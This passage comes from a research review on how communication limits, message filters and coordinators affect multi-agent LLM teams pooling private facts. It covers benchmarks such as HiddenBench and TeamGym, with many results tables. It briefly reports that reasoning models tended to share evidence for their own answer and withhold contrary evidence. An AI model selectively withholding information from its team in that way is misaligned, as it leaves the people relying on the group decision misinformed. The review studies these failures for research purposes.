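Chun and Ahmed also masked one kind of content at a time before passing messages on. Masking the answers raised average accuracy in mathematics from 61% to 68% for one model and from 56% to 64% for the other. Masking the reasoning changed each model's average accuracy in each subject by less than two points, although it sometimes greatly raised or lowered the accuracy of individual teams. The masking results are less reliable than the counts because some of them are hard to believe. In one type of team, masking statements that an answer had not changed raised accuracy on code from 35% to 100%, even though fewer than 1%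 of that team's messages contained such a statement.

### Results from later models

*Silo-Bench* tested three models from 2025 with downloadable weights, and stronger models have appeared since. Newer models still show some of the same weaknesses. The lead agents described above were impatient, and the larger Qwen3.5 model misread a complete table in Chu and Shen's lookup test.

In *TeamGym*, Park and colleagues measured integration by editing finished discussions. They added sentences that correctly combined facts already in the transcript, then asked for a new decision. The additions would have made no difference if the decision maker had already combined the facts itself. They raised success by 14.6 points when the smaller of two Qwen3 models had held the discussion and made the decision, and by 17.7 points for the larger one. When GPT-5.5 decided from the same transcripts, the gains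 were only 5.7 and 8.2 points. The stronger reader had missed less, but it had still missed something. (A few of the added sentences combined a fact with one of the answer options, not with another fact.)

The way a coordinator asks questions also affects team performance. On 59 finance problems given to the Qwen3 models, Park and colleagues compared teams whose coordinator questioned one participant at a time with teams whose members spoke in turn. Coordinated teams trailed by 17.8 points when each participant had one needed fact, and by 31.4 points when one participant had nearly all of them. The coordinator often asked that participant about only part of what it knew. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra disadvantage.

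Training can improve how a team uses the channel it has. Park and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen2.5 model only for the team's final decision. On new four-person finance problems, its score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, and the share of discussions in which everyone spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. In a separate check on validation problems, the trained and untrained versions each made final decisions from both sets of discussions. Decisions based on the trained version's discussions scored about 7 points higher, whichever version made them. The model had therefore learned to hold better discussions, but not to draw better conclusions from them.

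### Why weak agents can hide the cost of a restriction

The main objection to this view is that restricting a channel does little harm to agents that cannot use it. Suppose the necessary facts reach the decision maker with probability d, and it then combines them correctly with probability u. Ignoring lucky guesses, the team succeeds with probability d × u. A restriction that reduces d from 1 to 0.6 therefore lowers the success rate by 0.4u. That is 36 percentage points if u is 0.9, but only 4 points if u is 0.1, which a small experiment could easily miss.

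In *Silo-Bench*, Qwen3 teams succeeded 8.2% of the time, so banning all messages could have lowered their success by at most 8.2 points. Even if an experimenter closes a channel today and sees no effect, the same restriction could lower the success of better agents.

Some agents already perform much worse when they cannot communicate. *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents acting in simulated physical environments, reports that switching off communication lowered performance across models. The drop was larger on tasks whose steps must happen in order, and it grew with team size.

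Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Teams of five that shared their findings solved 8.0% of the games, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. It took 33 independent agents to match the team. The agents all started with the same information and gained private facts from their own attempts. Clearing a level also proved that they had made progress. On command-line tasks without such clear feedback, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

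Samway and colleagues compared coding teams with and without a tool for sending messages during the work, using three GPT-5.6 models of different strengths. Among lightly instructed teams, those using the strongest model, Sol, wrote 3.4 times as much text as those using the weakest, Luna. The tool made no clear difference to the scores of Sol or the middle model, but it lowered Luna's by 4.4 to 7.1 points.

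In the teams without the tool, the lead still gave each worker its task and received its final report. Most of the extra messages in the other teams were progress updates to the same lead, so removing them probably withheld few facts that it needed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that even strong agents get nothing from a channel, but it does show that more messages can be useless when agents can already get the necessary information another way.

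### An experiment that could settle the question

Restricting communication can seem harmless only because the agents are too weak to benefit from more of it. To test for this, an experimenter would have to run the same information-pooling tasks with several communication limits and several levels of agent skill. The limits could range from no messages, through a tight limit, to unlimited messages. The agents could be models of increasing strength, or one model before and after training in teamwork. The experimenter would also have to measure how well each one performs when given all the information, as a baseline.

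The effect of restricting the channel can be measured as each team's success with the open channel minus its success with the restricted one. As the agents improve, this difference should stay small if the channel rarely matters, but grow if the agents' weakness was masking the harm from restricting it.

Better agents may also write shorter and better messages, so the loss from restricting communication could grow at first and then shrink. Tasks with a known minimum of communication would help separate limits that better agents might overcome from limits that no agent can. In the 64-entry lookup task, for example, no agent can guarantee the right answer from a one-way message shorter than 64 bits, but a better agent may learn to fit the table into the message when the limit is higher.

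The experimenter could also supply the missing skills, much as Yadav and colleagues did when they automated requests and replies. A program could put every necessary fact into the messages, and a strong model could read them. If the restriction lowers performance only when agents have this help, the unaided agents' weakness was hiding its effect.

Supporters would probably reply that designers have to work with the agents they have, and that teaching them to ask and wait will help more than widening the channel. They could add that stronger models do not automatically use a channel better. Across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, general ability correlated only weakly with team performance (0.16). But eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and all of them date from 2025.

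A stronger reply is that better agents may need less discussion. In *TeamGym*, when a Qwen3 model made the final decision, teams did better if participants could read earlier messages than if they all answered at the same time. When the stronger GPT-5.5 made the decision, teams did best if participants answered at the same time, so keeping them from reading each other's messages no longer did any harm.

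But that restriction still let every participant send its facts to the decision maker. Even GPT-5.5 teams did worse when Park and colleagues set a 32-token limit that kept facts out of their messages. A simple first step in the experiment would be to repeat that test with weaker models and see whether the same limit hurts them less.

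## The view that a few well-chosen messages are enough

There are three main arguments for keeping only a few well-chosen messages. The first is that agents have less to read. When six agents all read each other's answers, each round of discussion adds 30 answers to the team's reading, but if each agent reads only two others' answers, a round adds 12. Agents also see less irrelevant text that could distract them, and a wrong message misleads only the agents that receive it.

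### Early results from debates

*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of having fewer communication links between agents in mathematics debates. Each debate had six agents running on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and a majority vote settled any disagreement that remained after several rounds. Every arrangement of links started from the same opening answers, which reduced the effect of luck.

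| Colleagues each agent reads | Accuracy, algebra | Accuracy, school mathematics | Input tokens saved, algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (everyone) | 64.0% | 84.5% | – |
| 4 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 41.5% |

Each test used only 100 problems, and accuracy rose and fell without a clear pattern as links were removed. The table is therefore good evidence that these teams could use about 40% fewer input tokens with no visible loss of accuracy, but it doesn't do much to show that fewer links improve answers.

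To find out why, the researchers showed a single agent various mixtures of right and wrong solutions to three school problems. Seeing more solutions helped the agent when most of them were right, but made it more likely to go wrong when most were wrong. Agents also rarely changed their answers once everyone agreed, so teams with fewer links, which took longer to agree, had more time to correct mistakes.

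Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Cut the Crap*, deleted links at random from teams of four GPT-3.5 agents taking MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing 10% to 30% of the links raised accuracy by up to 2.8%. They also built AgentPrune, a program that learns which links to delete. It gives every link a weight, lets the team solve a few problems with different samples of links, and raises the weights of links that appear in successful runs. A mathematical penalty favours simple patterns of links. The program then deletes the links with the lowest weights and keeps the rest of the network fixed.

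On a set of school mathematics problems, AgentPrune cut the cost of running GPTSwarm, an existing system with five GPT-4 agents, from $234.76 to $57.17, while accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.6%. On MMLU, the cost halved and accuracy fell by about one point. Pruning also limited the damage from bad messages. When the researchers tampered with agents' instructions, a fully connected team scored 78.4% on MMLU and a pruned team scored 83.9%.

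In both studies, every agent received the same question, so no deleted message could have contained a private fact. The messages were largely interchangeable, so it mattered little which ones were deleted. Consistent with this, the more recent *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) reports that simply assigning each debater different colleagues at random improves cost-efficiency.

One private fact cannot replace another. If six agents sit in a ring and each reads messages only from its two neighbours, a private fact needs three rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side, and it arrives only if the agents in between repeat it. Li, Du and colleagues saw a mild version of this delay in a team of one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral 7B agents. The team averaged 67.0% when the GPT-3.5 agent was linked to everyone and 65.8% when it was linked to only one colleague, which had to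 pass on the stronger agent's contribution.

AgentPrune has a further problem with private facts. On simple tasks, it learns a network from five or ten problems and uses that network for all the others. This would work for an information-pooling task if the same agent always held the important facts, but not if different agents held them in different problems. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes a more flexible method, which chooses links during the discussion based on agents' confidence, disagreements and past reliability. But confidence may be a poor guide to who has a needed fact. In the evacuation task, for example, agent 2 knows about the dam but has no reason to be confident.

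### What a short message discards

An ideal reader never does worse with more information, so the argument for short messages depends on the limits of real readers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, express the trade-off in a formula. They consider agents that work on a task one after another, and use these symbols:

- M is everything the first agent has read and written.
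- m is the message it sends to the next agent.
- X is the next agent's own instructions and starting information.
- Y is what the next agent has to work out.

The useful information that the message loses is

Δ = I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X)

They score a message by I(M; m) − βI(m; Y | X), where lower is better. The first term counts everything the message carries, and the second gives credit for the useful part. The weight β is larger for more capable readers, which can pick out useful details from a long text. Sending all of M scores H(M) − βI(M; Y | X). Subtracting the score of the short message from this gives the gain from shortening:

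G = H(M | m) − βΔ

H(M | m) is the amount of material left out, and β is the weight on each useful bit lost. Suppose the first agent has 100 bits of material and sends 10, leaving out 90 and losing 2 useful bits. If β is 10, the gain is 90 − (10 × 2) = 70. If β is 60, the gain is 90 − (60 × 2) = −30, so the same message does harm.

The formula counts every omitted bit as a benefit, even if it would not have distracted anyone, so G does not predict a success rate. Yu and colleagues also did not measure β, and they judged how much a message had to carry from the structure of each task. They could still test the direction of the effect. Short messages should help when the next agent needs little information and hurt when it needs many details, especially if that agent is a strong model.

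They compared two arrangements on five benchmarks. In one, a single agent worked through a list of subtasks and could always see its full history. In the other, a team split the list, with a separate agent for each subtask. Each agent saw only its instructions and a message from the agent before it. The table gives the team's score minus the single agent's, in percentage points.

| Task | What the message must carry | Qwen2.5-7B (weakest) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B (strongest) |
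|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a text game | An object's location and state | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Filling in a table by web research | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Trip planning, common-sense checks | A few local details | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Prices, features and pages visited | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Trip planning, hard constraints | Details of the whole trip | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
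| Office work (WorkBench) | Exact IDs, times and addresses | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

Trip planning gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers judged the same plans on both common sense and hard constraints. With the strongest model, splitting the work slightly improved the plans' common sense, for example in the choice of transport, but the plans met hard constraints, such as a total budget, much less often. An agent can check that a hotel is suitable while knowing little about the rest of the trip, but to check the total budget it needs to know what everything else costs.

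The single agent in this comparison had to follow a list of subtasks that someone else wrote. With the strongest model, a single agent without the list completed 90.3% of the household chores, and the team completed 89.5%. So for that model, short messages only made up for the harm the list did.

Yu and colleagues also deleted the object's location and state from the household messages. Success fell by 1.5 points for each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 points for the strongest. This fits the earlier argument that the harm from a restriction can be hard to detect when the agents are weak. All three drops were small, probably because an agent in a house can look for the object again. In a hidden-profile task, an agent usually cannot recover information that another agent failed to share.

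### Teams with and without a coordinator

A designer also has to decide which agents should talk to each other at all. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with several kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to spend. Three of the team types differ mainly in who can send messages to whom:

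- Independent: the agents work alone, and a final step joins their results without comparing them.
- Centralized: a coordinator hands out work and collects the findings, and the workers have no contact with each other.
- Decentralized: all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate.

The table shows how much higher or lower each team's average success rate was, as a percentage of the single agent's rate.

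| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

On a sixth benchmark, of command-line tasks, independent teams did 2% better than a single agent and centralized teams did 19% worse. That benchmark and the software benchmark used only 20 problems for each combination of model and team, so small differences on them mean little.

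The financial results support narrow communication. Agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately, and most of the gain came without the agents communicating at all. Adding a coordinator brought a further gain, and letting every agent talk to every other did no better than using a coordinator. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. Teams split such steps among different agents and used up their budget on coordination.

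The web research results are harder to interpret. Teams whose members worked independently did much worse than teams whose members communicated, which suggests that the messages mattered. But the independent teams also had no agent to compare their members' results. A coordinator that read all the reports at the end might have closed much of the gap without any messages during the work.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often agents failed to use previously established information that a step required. The rate was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralized teams and 8.3% in centralized ones. A central coordinator therefore kept more information in use than open debate did, even though the workers never communicated with each other directly.

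Cutting all contact did not contain errors, however. Errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in decentralized teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones, as measured by the extra work that coordination failures cause. Wrong final answers increased only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Messages can spread mistakes, but they can also help other agents catch them.

The study is less convincing on how many messages a team needs. Its formula for the success rate is 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c), where c is the number of messages per turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that performance levels off near 0.39 messages per turn. A fourth type of team, which combined a coordinator with some direct contact, sent 0.24 messages per turn. The formula gives it a success rate of about 33%, but it achieved 45.2%.

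None of these benchmarks gave agents private facts at the start. Any agent could have looked up what another found, so the results are better evidence about how to divide work than about how to pool information that only one agent can access.

### How Consilience chooses the next message

Babu and colleagues directly tested selective communication on hidden profiles. Their controller, Consilience, receives no private facts and runs a five-step loop.

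1. **Measure the discussion.** Each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller calculates how uncertain the group is on average and how much its members disagree. An LLM helps to judge whether the last message repeated old information or added a relevant fact. The controller also records the length of the transcript and checks for premature agreement. If the group gives one option 90% early on and the last message scored only 0.1 for new evidence, premature agreement is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. A weighted sum turns the six measurements into one score, J, where lower is better.
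2. **Propose an action.** The simplest version of the controller follows fixed rules, given in the table below. Other versions use an LLM or a small neural network.
3. **Check the proposal.** The controller tries every action on a copy of the discussion. The proposal's regret is the J that follows from it minus the lowest J that any action achieves. If the regret is above a threshold, the controller replaces the proposal with the best action.
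4. **Pick a speaker.** The chosen agent writes a message that everyone can read, and the loop starts again.
5. **Stop and vote.** The rule-based version allows a vote after a minimum number of rounds if one option has strong support, disagreement is low and there is no sign of premature agreement. Discussion also ends at a fixed maximum number of rounds.

| State of the discussion | Action | Speaker |
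|---|---|---|
| High confidence but little recent evidence | Challenge the leading option | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Strong disagreement | Ask for the reasons behind it | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Repetitive or uninformative messages | Ask for one new fact | The agent that has spoken least |
| None of these | Ask for brief evidence for or against an option | The agent that has spoken least |

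The threshold comes from the regrets in earlier discussions. With 19 discussions and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, it is the 18th smallest regret. If a new discussion is comparable to the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's proposal in a given round has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold. This guarantee applies to J one step ahead and does not make the group's final answer more certain.

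Suppose agents 1, 3 and 4 in the evacuation task have spoken and the group is leaning towards West City. If the messages become repetitive, the controller asks the agent that has spoken least for one new fact. That is agent 2, whose only private fact is about the dam. The controller can therefore bring out the decisive fact without being told that it exists.

On HiddenBench, the rule-based version averaged 83% across 12 models, against 26% for agents that spoke in a fixed order. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version for that model matched or beat agents that had all the facts.

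Careful selection probably explains only part of this improvement. Consilience marks the facts that only one agent can see and prompts that agent to share relevant evidence, whereas HiddenBench's standard prompt does not state that agents have different facts. Qwen3-8B agents still succeeded in 82.75% of 400 trials with two versions of the controller when Babu and colleagues had them follow actions picked at random from those that passed the check, compared with 14.9% in the fixed-order discussions. In a separate test, choosing speakers in a fixed order worked nearly as well as Consilience's own rule. Asking for evidence seems to have mattered more than picking the best moment or speaker.

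Results from removing one action at a time support this. Average accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the request for brief evidence, by 3.8 without the request for a new fact, and by 1.2 without challenges. Removing requests to explain disagreements did not lower it.

Shorter discussions had mixed results. In the random-choice test, an LLM controller averaged 82.75% success over 9.5 rounds when it could not end the discussion, and 63% over 5.4 rounds when it could call a vote. But on a separate set of travel-planning problems, letting the controller call a vote raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 66.8%. The controller could not reliably identify when the group had enough information.

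A short transcript also leaves out most of the communication. To check a proposal in a four-agent team, Consilience has to write four trial messages and collect four agents' reactions to each. This takes 20 model calls for one public message, not counting the calls that judge the messages. The controller chooses which message to publish after the agents have read the candidates in these trials, so it does not have to predict their effect. A filter cannot work this way if it must keep private data from other agents or reduce the amount of data sent.

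### When a designer can know what to keep

An ordinary filter has to select the facts that matter before anyone has combined them, which can be impossible if it evaluates each fact separately. Each connector type is worthless without the other, so a filter that ranks facts by their individual value would put both at the bottom.

Consilience's score has a related weakness, since it covers only the effect of the next message. News of the dam could make a confident group uncertain and divided, and both changes make J worse. The credit for new evidence and the end of the premature agreement would improve it, so the net effect depends on the weights the designer chose.

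Small filtering errors also add up when a decision needs several facts. If a filter keeps each needed fact with 95% probability, independently of the others, it keeps all the facts 81% of the time when four are needed and 60% of the time when ten are needed. In an ordinary debate, losing one of ten similar arguments would usually make little difference.

A designer can choose the messages safely when the form of the task determines what the recipient needs. An agent that fetches an object needs its location, whatever the object is. A recipient that knows what it is missing can ask for it, as in Chu and Shen's lookup task, where one question replaced a whole manual. If the parts of a task are independent, as in the web research that Yu and colleagues tested, the agents may not need to inform each other. If the same kind of problem recurs with the same division of knowledge, a designer can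 learn from past cases which messages mattered.

Choosing messages carefully does not help when a fact's importance depends on another fact that neither the sender nor the filter has. Writing a message only for the next agent in line is also risky, because a later agent may need a detail that the next one does not. A designer can reduce the damage by keeping the original material available. In Ao and colleagues' scheduling test, a reviewer with access to the records could recover what the short reports had left out.

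A coordinator that cannot judge facts can still notice which agents have said little and ask them for more. This worked well on HiddenBench, where an agent's private information is brief enough that one request can elicit it. It would help less if each agent had a long file, because an agent could speak often and still leave out the one line that mattered. Coordinators in *TeamGym* made a similar mistake when they asked a well-informed participant about only part of its information.

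When there are only a few short facts, as in the evacuation task, choosing which ones to share saves almost nothing, and a designer could instead have every agent share everything before the group starts to decide.

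## Does disclosing every private fact rescue group decisions?

If AI teams choose wrongly because agents don't share what they know, forcing every agent to disclose its private facts should prevent most of their mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 HiddenBench tasks with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agents were right 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussions, and 92.6% of the time when a program added everything each agent knew to its first message.

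The three views of restriction first disagree about how to interpret this result. Missing facts clearly caused most of the failures, which fits the view that teams need the information that restrictions take away. But the agents were free to send their facts, so the failures also fit the view that agents waste the channels they have. Each agent had only one private fact, so a few short messages would have been enough to share them all.

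### How HiddenBench builds and checks its tasks

HiddenBench contains 65 hidden profiles. Li and colleagues wrote three of them, including the evacuation task, adapted five from studies of human groups, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They told it to write a scenario with at least three options, shared facts that favour a wrong option, and one private fact for each agent. The wrong option should still look best to an agent that knows the shared facts and any single private fact. All the facts together should leave only the right option, and taking away any private fact should make the answer uncertain.

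GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks. GPT-4.1 agents then answered each one without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts split. Li and colleagues kept the 57 tasks that the agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with the facts split. Passing both thresholds does not show that a task requires every private fact, so teams may be able to solve some tasks without hearing all of those facts.

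The selection also makes the 92.6% less surprising. GPT-4.1 had already solved most of these tasks when it had every fact, so it was likely to do well once a program put every fact into the discussion.

### Results for 15 models

Li and colleagues ran ten sessions of every task with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. A model's score is the share of its agents that chose the right option. When the facts were split among agents who had not yet discussed them, scores ranged from 8.2% to 21.7%. This is worse than guessing at random among the three options, because the shared facts are misleading. Discussion raised the average to 30.1%, about the same as random guessing. Single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

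Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest after discussion, at 67.1%, 31 points below its score with all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0% and the smaller Flash-Lite 39.4%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than it did with all the facts, and GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion.

A model's skill at reasoning from all the facts did not reliably predict how well its teams did. GPT-5 models, for example, were not substantially better in teams than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. In the transcripts, agents using the best models said when a colleague's fact was new to them and asked for more, while agents using weaker models agreed on an answer before the private facts came up. Stronger models have since replaced these GPT and Gemini models, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

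### From no discussion to forced disclosure

Li and colleagues changed the discussions in several ways to find out what was going wrong. Some tests used only the three tasks they had written themselves, while others added 15 more picked at random. The table gives the success rates for GPT-4.1.

| Condition | Number of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Split facts, no discussion | 3 | 0.8% |
| Free discussion, 5 rounds | 3 | 10.8% |
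| Free discussion, 15 rounds | 3 | 23.3% |
| Free discussion, 20 rounds | 3 | 13.3% |
| Prompt says that agents have different facts | 3 | 36.7% |
| Prompt says to share all information | 3 | 46.7% |
| All facts from the start, no discussion | 3 | 73.3% |
| Free discussion | 18 | 3.7% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 18 | 24.1% |
| Exchange, then decide | 18 | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure | 18 | 92.6% |

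More rounds gave the agents more chances to mention their private facts, but did not reliably help. Telling them to share everything doubled their success rate, but they still succeeded much less often than agents that had all the facts. The standard prompt asked for one or two sentences per message, which may have limited how much they shared. Forced disclosure avoided this problem because the program, not the agent, added the facts.

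In the exchange-then-decide protocol, agents spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option may be wrong. They then summarize the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain before voting. They are never told that their facts differ. The protocol raised success from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% for Flash-Lite.

This is good evidence that short, structured messages can be enough, but weaker evidence that agents can choose the right facts to send. The average HiddenBench agent knows roughly four shared facts and one private one, so a request for one or two facts covers much of what it knows. An agent with a long document would have to choose much more carefully.

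When Li and colleagues had an agent summarize each round, Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 17.3% to 71.3%, far more than GPT-4.1, the other model they tested. Since a summary cannot contain a fact that nobody has mentioned, either the Gemini agents had already been disclosing facts that the other agents overlooked, or the summaries led them to disclose more.

The increase from 3.7% to 92.6% probably overstates how much forced disclosure would help on the whole benchmark. In another test, GPT-4.1 teams averaged 32.1% on HiddenBench's 58 four-agent tasks, so 3.7% is surprisingly low for a sample of mostly randomly chosen tasks. The sample may have been unusually hard, or the discussions may have run under different settings. An increase from 32.1% to 92.6% would still be about 60 points.

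Making agents disagree was a less reliable remedy. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, the group's success rate rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same change lowered the success rate of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Larger groups did worse. GPT-4.1 teams of three were right 51.4% of the time on seven tasks, and teams of four were right 32.1% of the time on 58 tasks. Li and colleagues generated five new tasks for each larger size, on which teams of five scored 18.0%, teams of six 28.3% and teams of seven 2.3%. Group size may not explain all of the decline, because the tasks differed and there were only five for each of the larger sizes.

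Larger teams may do worse partly because each extra agent brings another private fact that the team needs. The small chances of losing each fact add up, even if the agents are no worse at sharing.

### Do newer models disclose more?

The most recent results on HiddenBench come from Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. They ran 195 two-round discussions per model, covering all 65 tasks. They tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) with its reasoning mode off, and two small models from 2024. After each discussion, a separate call to the same model made a decision from the transcript, from no record, or from a list of all the facts.

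| Model | Group's own vote | From the transcript | From no record | From all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6% | 22.1% | 33.8% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 33.8% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 89.7% |

The newer DeepSeek model was much better than the small ones at using a complete set of facts, but its discussions were no better. It did worse after reading the transcript than after reading nothing, presumably because the agents mostly repeated shared facts that favour a wrong option. Its agents stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. The count used text matching, which would have missed paraphrases, so the true share is probably higher.

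Changing the prompt can sometimes help. When Imel and colleagues told agents to state their evidence before recommending anything, decisions from the Llama transcripts improved from 30.8% to 55.9%, but Qwen showed no detectable change. Asking for "a full, careful reply" made no detectable difference to either model. The request for one or two sentences was therefore probably not the main obstacle, although it remained in the prompt.

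Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on hidden profiles and found that reasoning models tended to disclose evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence, which is often what the team needs in such tasks. Turning reasoning off increased the benefit of discussion, mainly because agents became less likely to adopt the majority's answer.

Asking agents for their evidence improved the decisions of several models, through the exchange-then-decide protocol or, for Llama, a single instruction. Much of the failure on HiddenBench therefore comes from which information agents share, and a designer may be able to correct it without a better model. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

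### Facts from real documents

HiddenBench gives each agent a private fact in a sentence or two. TeamGym, from Park and colleagues, takes its facts from real documents and also tests whether agents can find those facts.

Its problems rest on what Park and colleagues call pivotal information, a set of facts that are together sufficient and individually necessary. Let S be a set of facts and Ω(S) all the versions of a problem that are consistent with S. If D*(v) is the set of best decisions in version v, S is sufficient when

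⋂ D*(v) ≠ ∅, taken over every v in Ω(S)

A set of facts S is sufficient if at least one decision is best whatever the missing information turns out to be. The facts in S are pivotal if S is sufficient but removing any one of them would make it insufficient.

Nobody can list every possible version of a real contract, so Park and colleagues approximated this definition. They started from a known correct decision and used the reasoning behind it to find the passages that support it. A model checked that these passages were enough to reach the decision. They then tested removing one passage at a time and kept only the passages whose removal made the decision uncertain. GPT-5.4, which had not helped to build the problems, later checked 134 of these removals in two of the collections and agreed with 129. For software repairs, which can have many correct solutions, Park and colleagues used a looser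 test of whether the facts helped a model write a working repair.

One problem asks for the number of digital customers per billion dollars of revenue for each of three divisions of the American healthcare company CVS. One participant knows that CVS has 47 million digital customers, and each of the other three knows one division's revenue. No participant can calculate any ratio alone, and comparing the divisions requires all four facts.

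Park and colleagues compared three conditions on 341 problems, using eight models:

- One agent receives all the pivotal facts.
- A team receives the same facts, one per participant, and a coordinator questions one participant at a time.
- The same team receives source documents that contain the facts, and participants have to find them.

Averaged over the models and the 12 collections, success was 63.4% in the first condition, 40.5% in the second and 20.6% in the third. The 22.9-point drop from the first to the second is the communication gap. Park and colleagues call the further 19.9-point drop the retrieval gap. A wider channel would not help a participant that failed to find its fact, but it might help one that found too much to fit into its message.

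Some of the communication gap comes from formatting failures. In the legal problems, success fell from 75.3% to 49.8%, a gap of 25.5 points, when the facts were split. But 123 of the 1,304 team attempts ended because a program could not read an agent's reply, and most of these failures involved Anthropic's Claude models. Among attempts that produced a readable decision, the gap was 20.5 points.

The average also hides large differences across models and kinds of work. GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model and the strongest of the eight, lost almost nothing on some problems and a lot on others.

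| Problems | One agent with all the facts | Team with split facts | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims about company filings | 86.7% | 86.7% | 0 |
| Calculating taxes | 93.3% | 91.1% | 2 |
| Calculations from company filings | 100% | 93.3% | 7 |
| Reviewing medical records | 96.6% | 65.5% | 31 |
| Answering questions about software | 84.4% | 43.8% | 41 |
| Repairing software | 72.2% | 19.4% | 53 |

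There were only 12 software repairs, so that gap is uncertain. But the pivotal facts for these repairs averaged about 3,600 tokens each, compared with 64 for the tax problems. A participant can copy a tax fact into a short message but has to decide which parts of a long program its colleagues need. A stronger model may close the gap on problems like HiddenBench's, where the facts are short, and still lose information when the facts are long.

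### How the best arrangement depends on who has the facts

Park and colleagues also varied how the participants communicated and how the facts were divided among them. On the legal problems, when everyone already knew one of the facts, teams in which each speaker chose the next did 3.9 points better than teams whose members all answered at once. When the team had an extra participant without any pivotal fact, teams that chose the next speaker did 9.8 points worse than those that answered at once.

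The table gives another example, from 44 tax problems and three models. Here the participants received their pivotal facts and source documents as well.

| How the team communicated | One fact per participant | Nearly all facts with one participant |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator questions one participant at a time | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| A coordinator asks everyone the same question | 41.2% | 28.0% |
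| Participants speak in a fixed order | 39.6% | 27.8% |
| Each speaker chooses the next | 46.0% | 37.1% |
| Everyone answers at once | 28.5% | 23.2% |

Asking all participants worked better than questioning them one at a time when every participant had a needed fact, but worse when most had nothing to contribute. Designers often do not know in advance who has the important facts, so they cannot simply pick the arrangement with the best average score.

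Training can teach agents to involve more of the team, but this does not always bring out more facts. When Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model to act as coordinator and participants on contract problems, the share of problems on which the coordinator questioned everyone rose from 80.6% to 100%, and the average score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. On merger agreements, which the training did not include, the coordinator again questioned everyone, but the score barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.6%.

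A second experiment trained participants to choose the next speaker themselves. On problems that involved checking claims about company filings, the score rose from 21.9% to 41.1%, and the share of pivotal facts that appeared in the discussion rose by 15.9 points. On the four-person finance problems described earlier, more participants spoke after training, but the number of pivotal facts in their messages did not clearly increase. Each experiment used a single training run, so the results might differ in another run.

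### Would an imposed filter do the same harm?

A recipient sees the same messages whether an agent doesn't share a fact or a filter deletes it. So a filter that removed the facts HiddenBench agents fail to disclose would have the same immediate effect on the decision. But an agent that hasn't shared a fact can still do so later if asked, which a permanent filter would prevent. A filter might also block facts that agents would never have sent, which would change nothing, or messages that would have misled the team.

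Park and colleagues' experiments show that imposing a limit on message length can do serious harm. The earlier figures for GPT-5.5 combined contracts and lawsuits, but almost all of the effect came from the lawsuits. Averaged over the other settings, success on lawsuits was 37.9% with a limit of 32 tokens and 79.3% with 128, while success on contracts was 76.4% and 77.8%. Lawsuits required a written answer and about ten facts on average, so teams had more opportunities to lose a fact than on contracts, which required two facts and a choice between given options.

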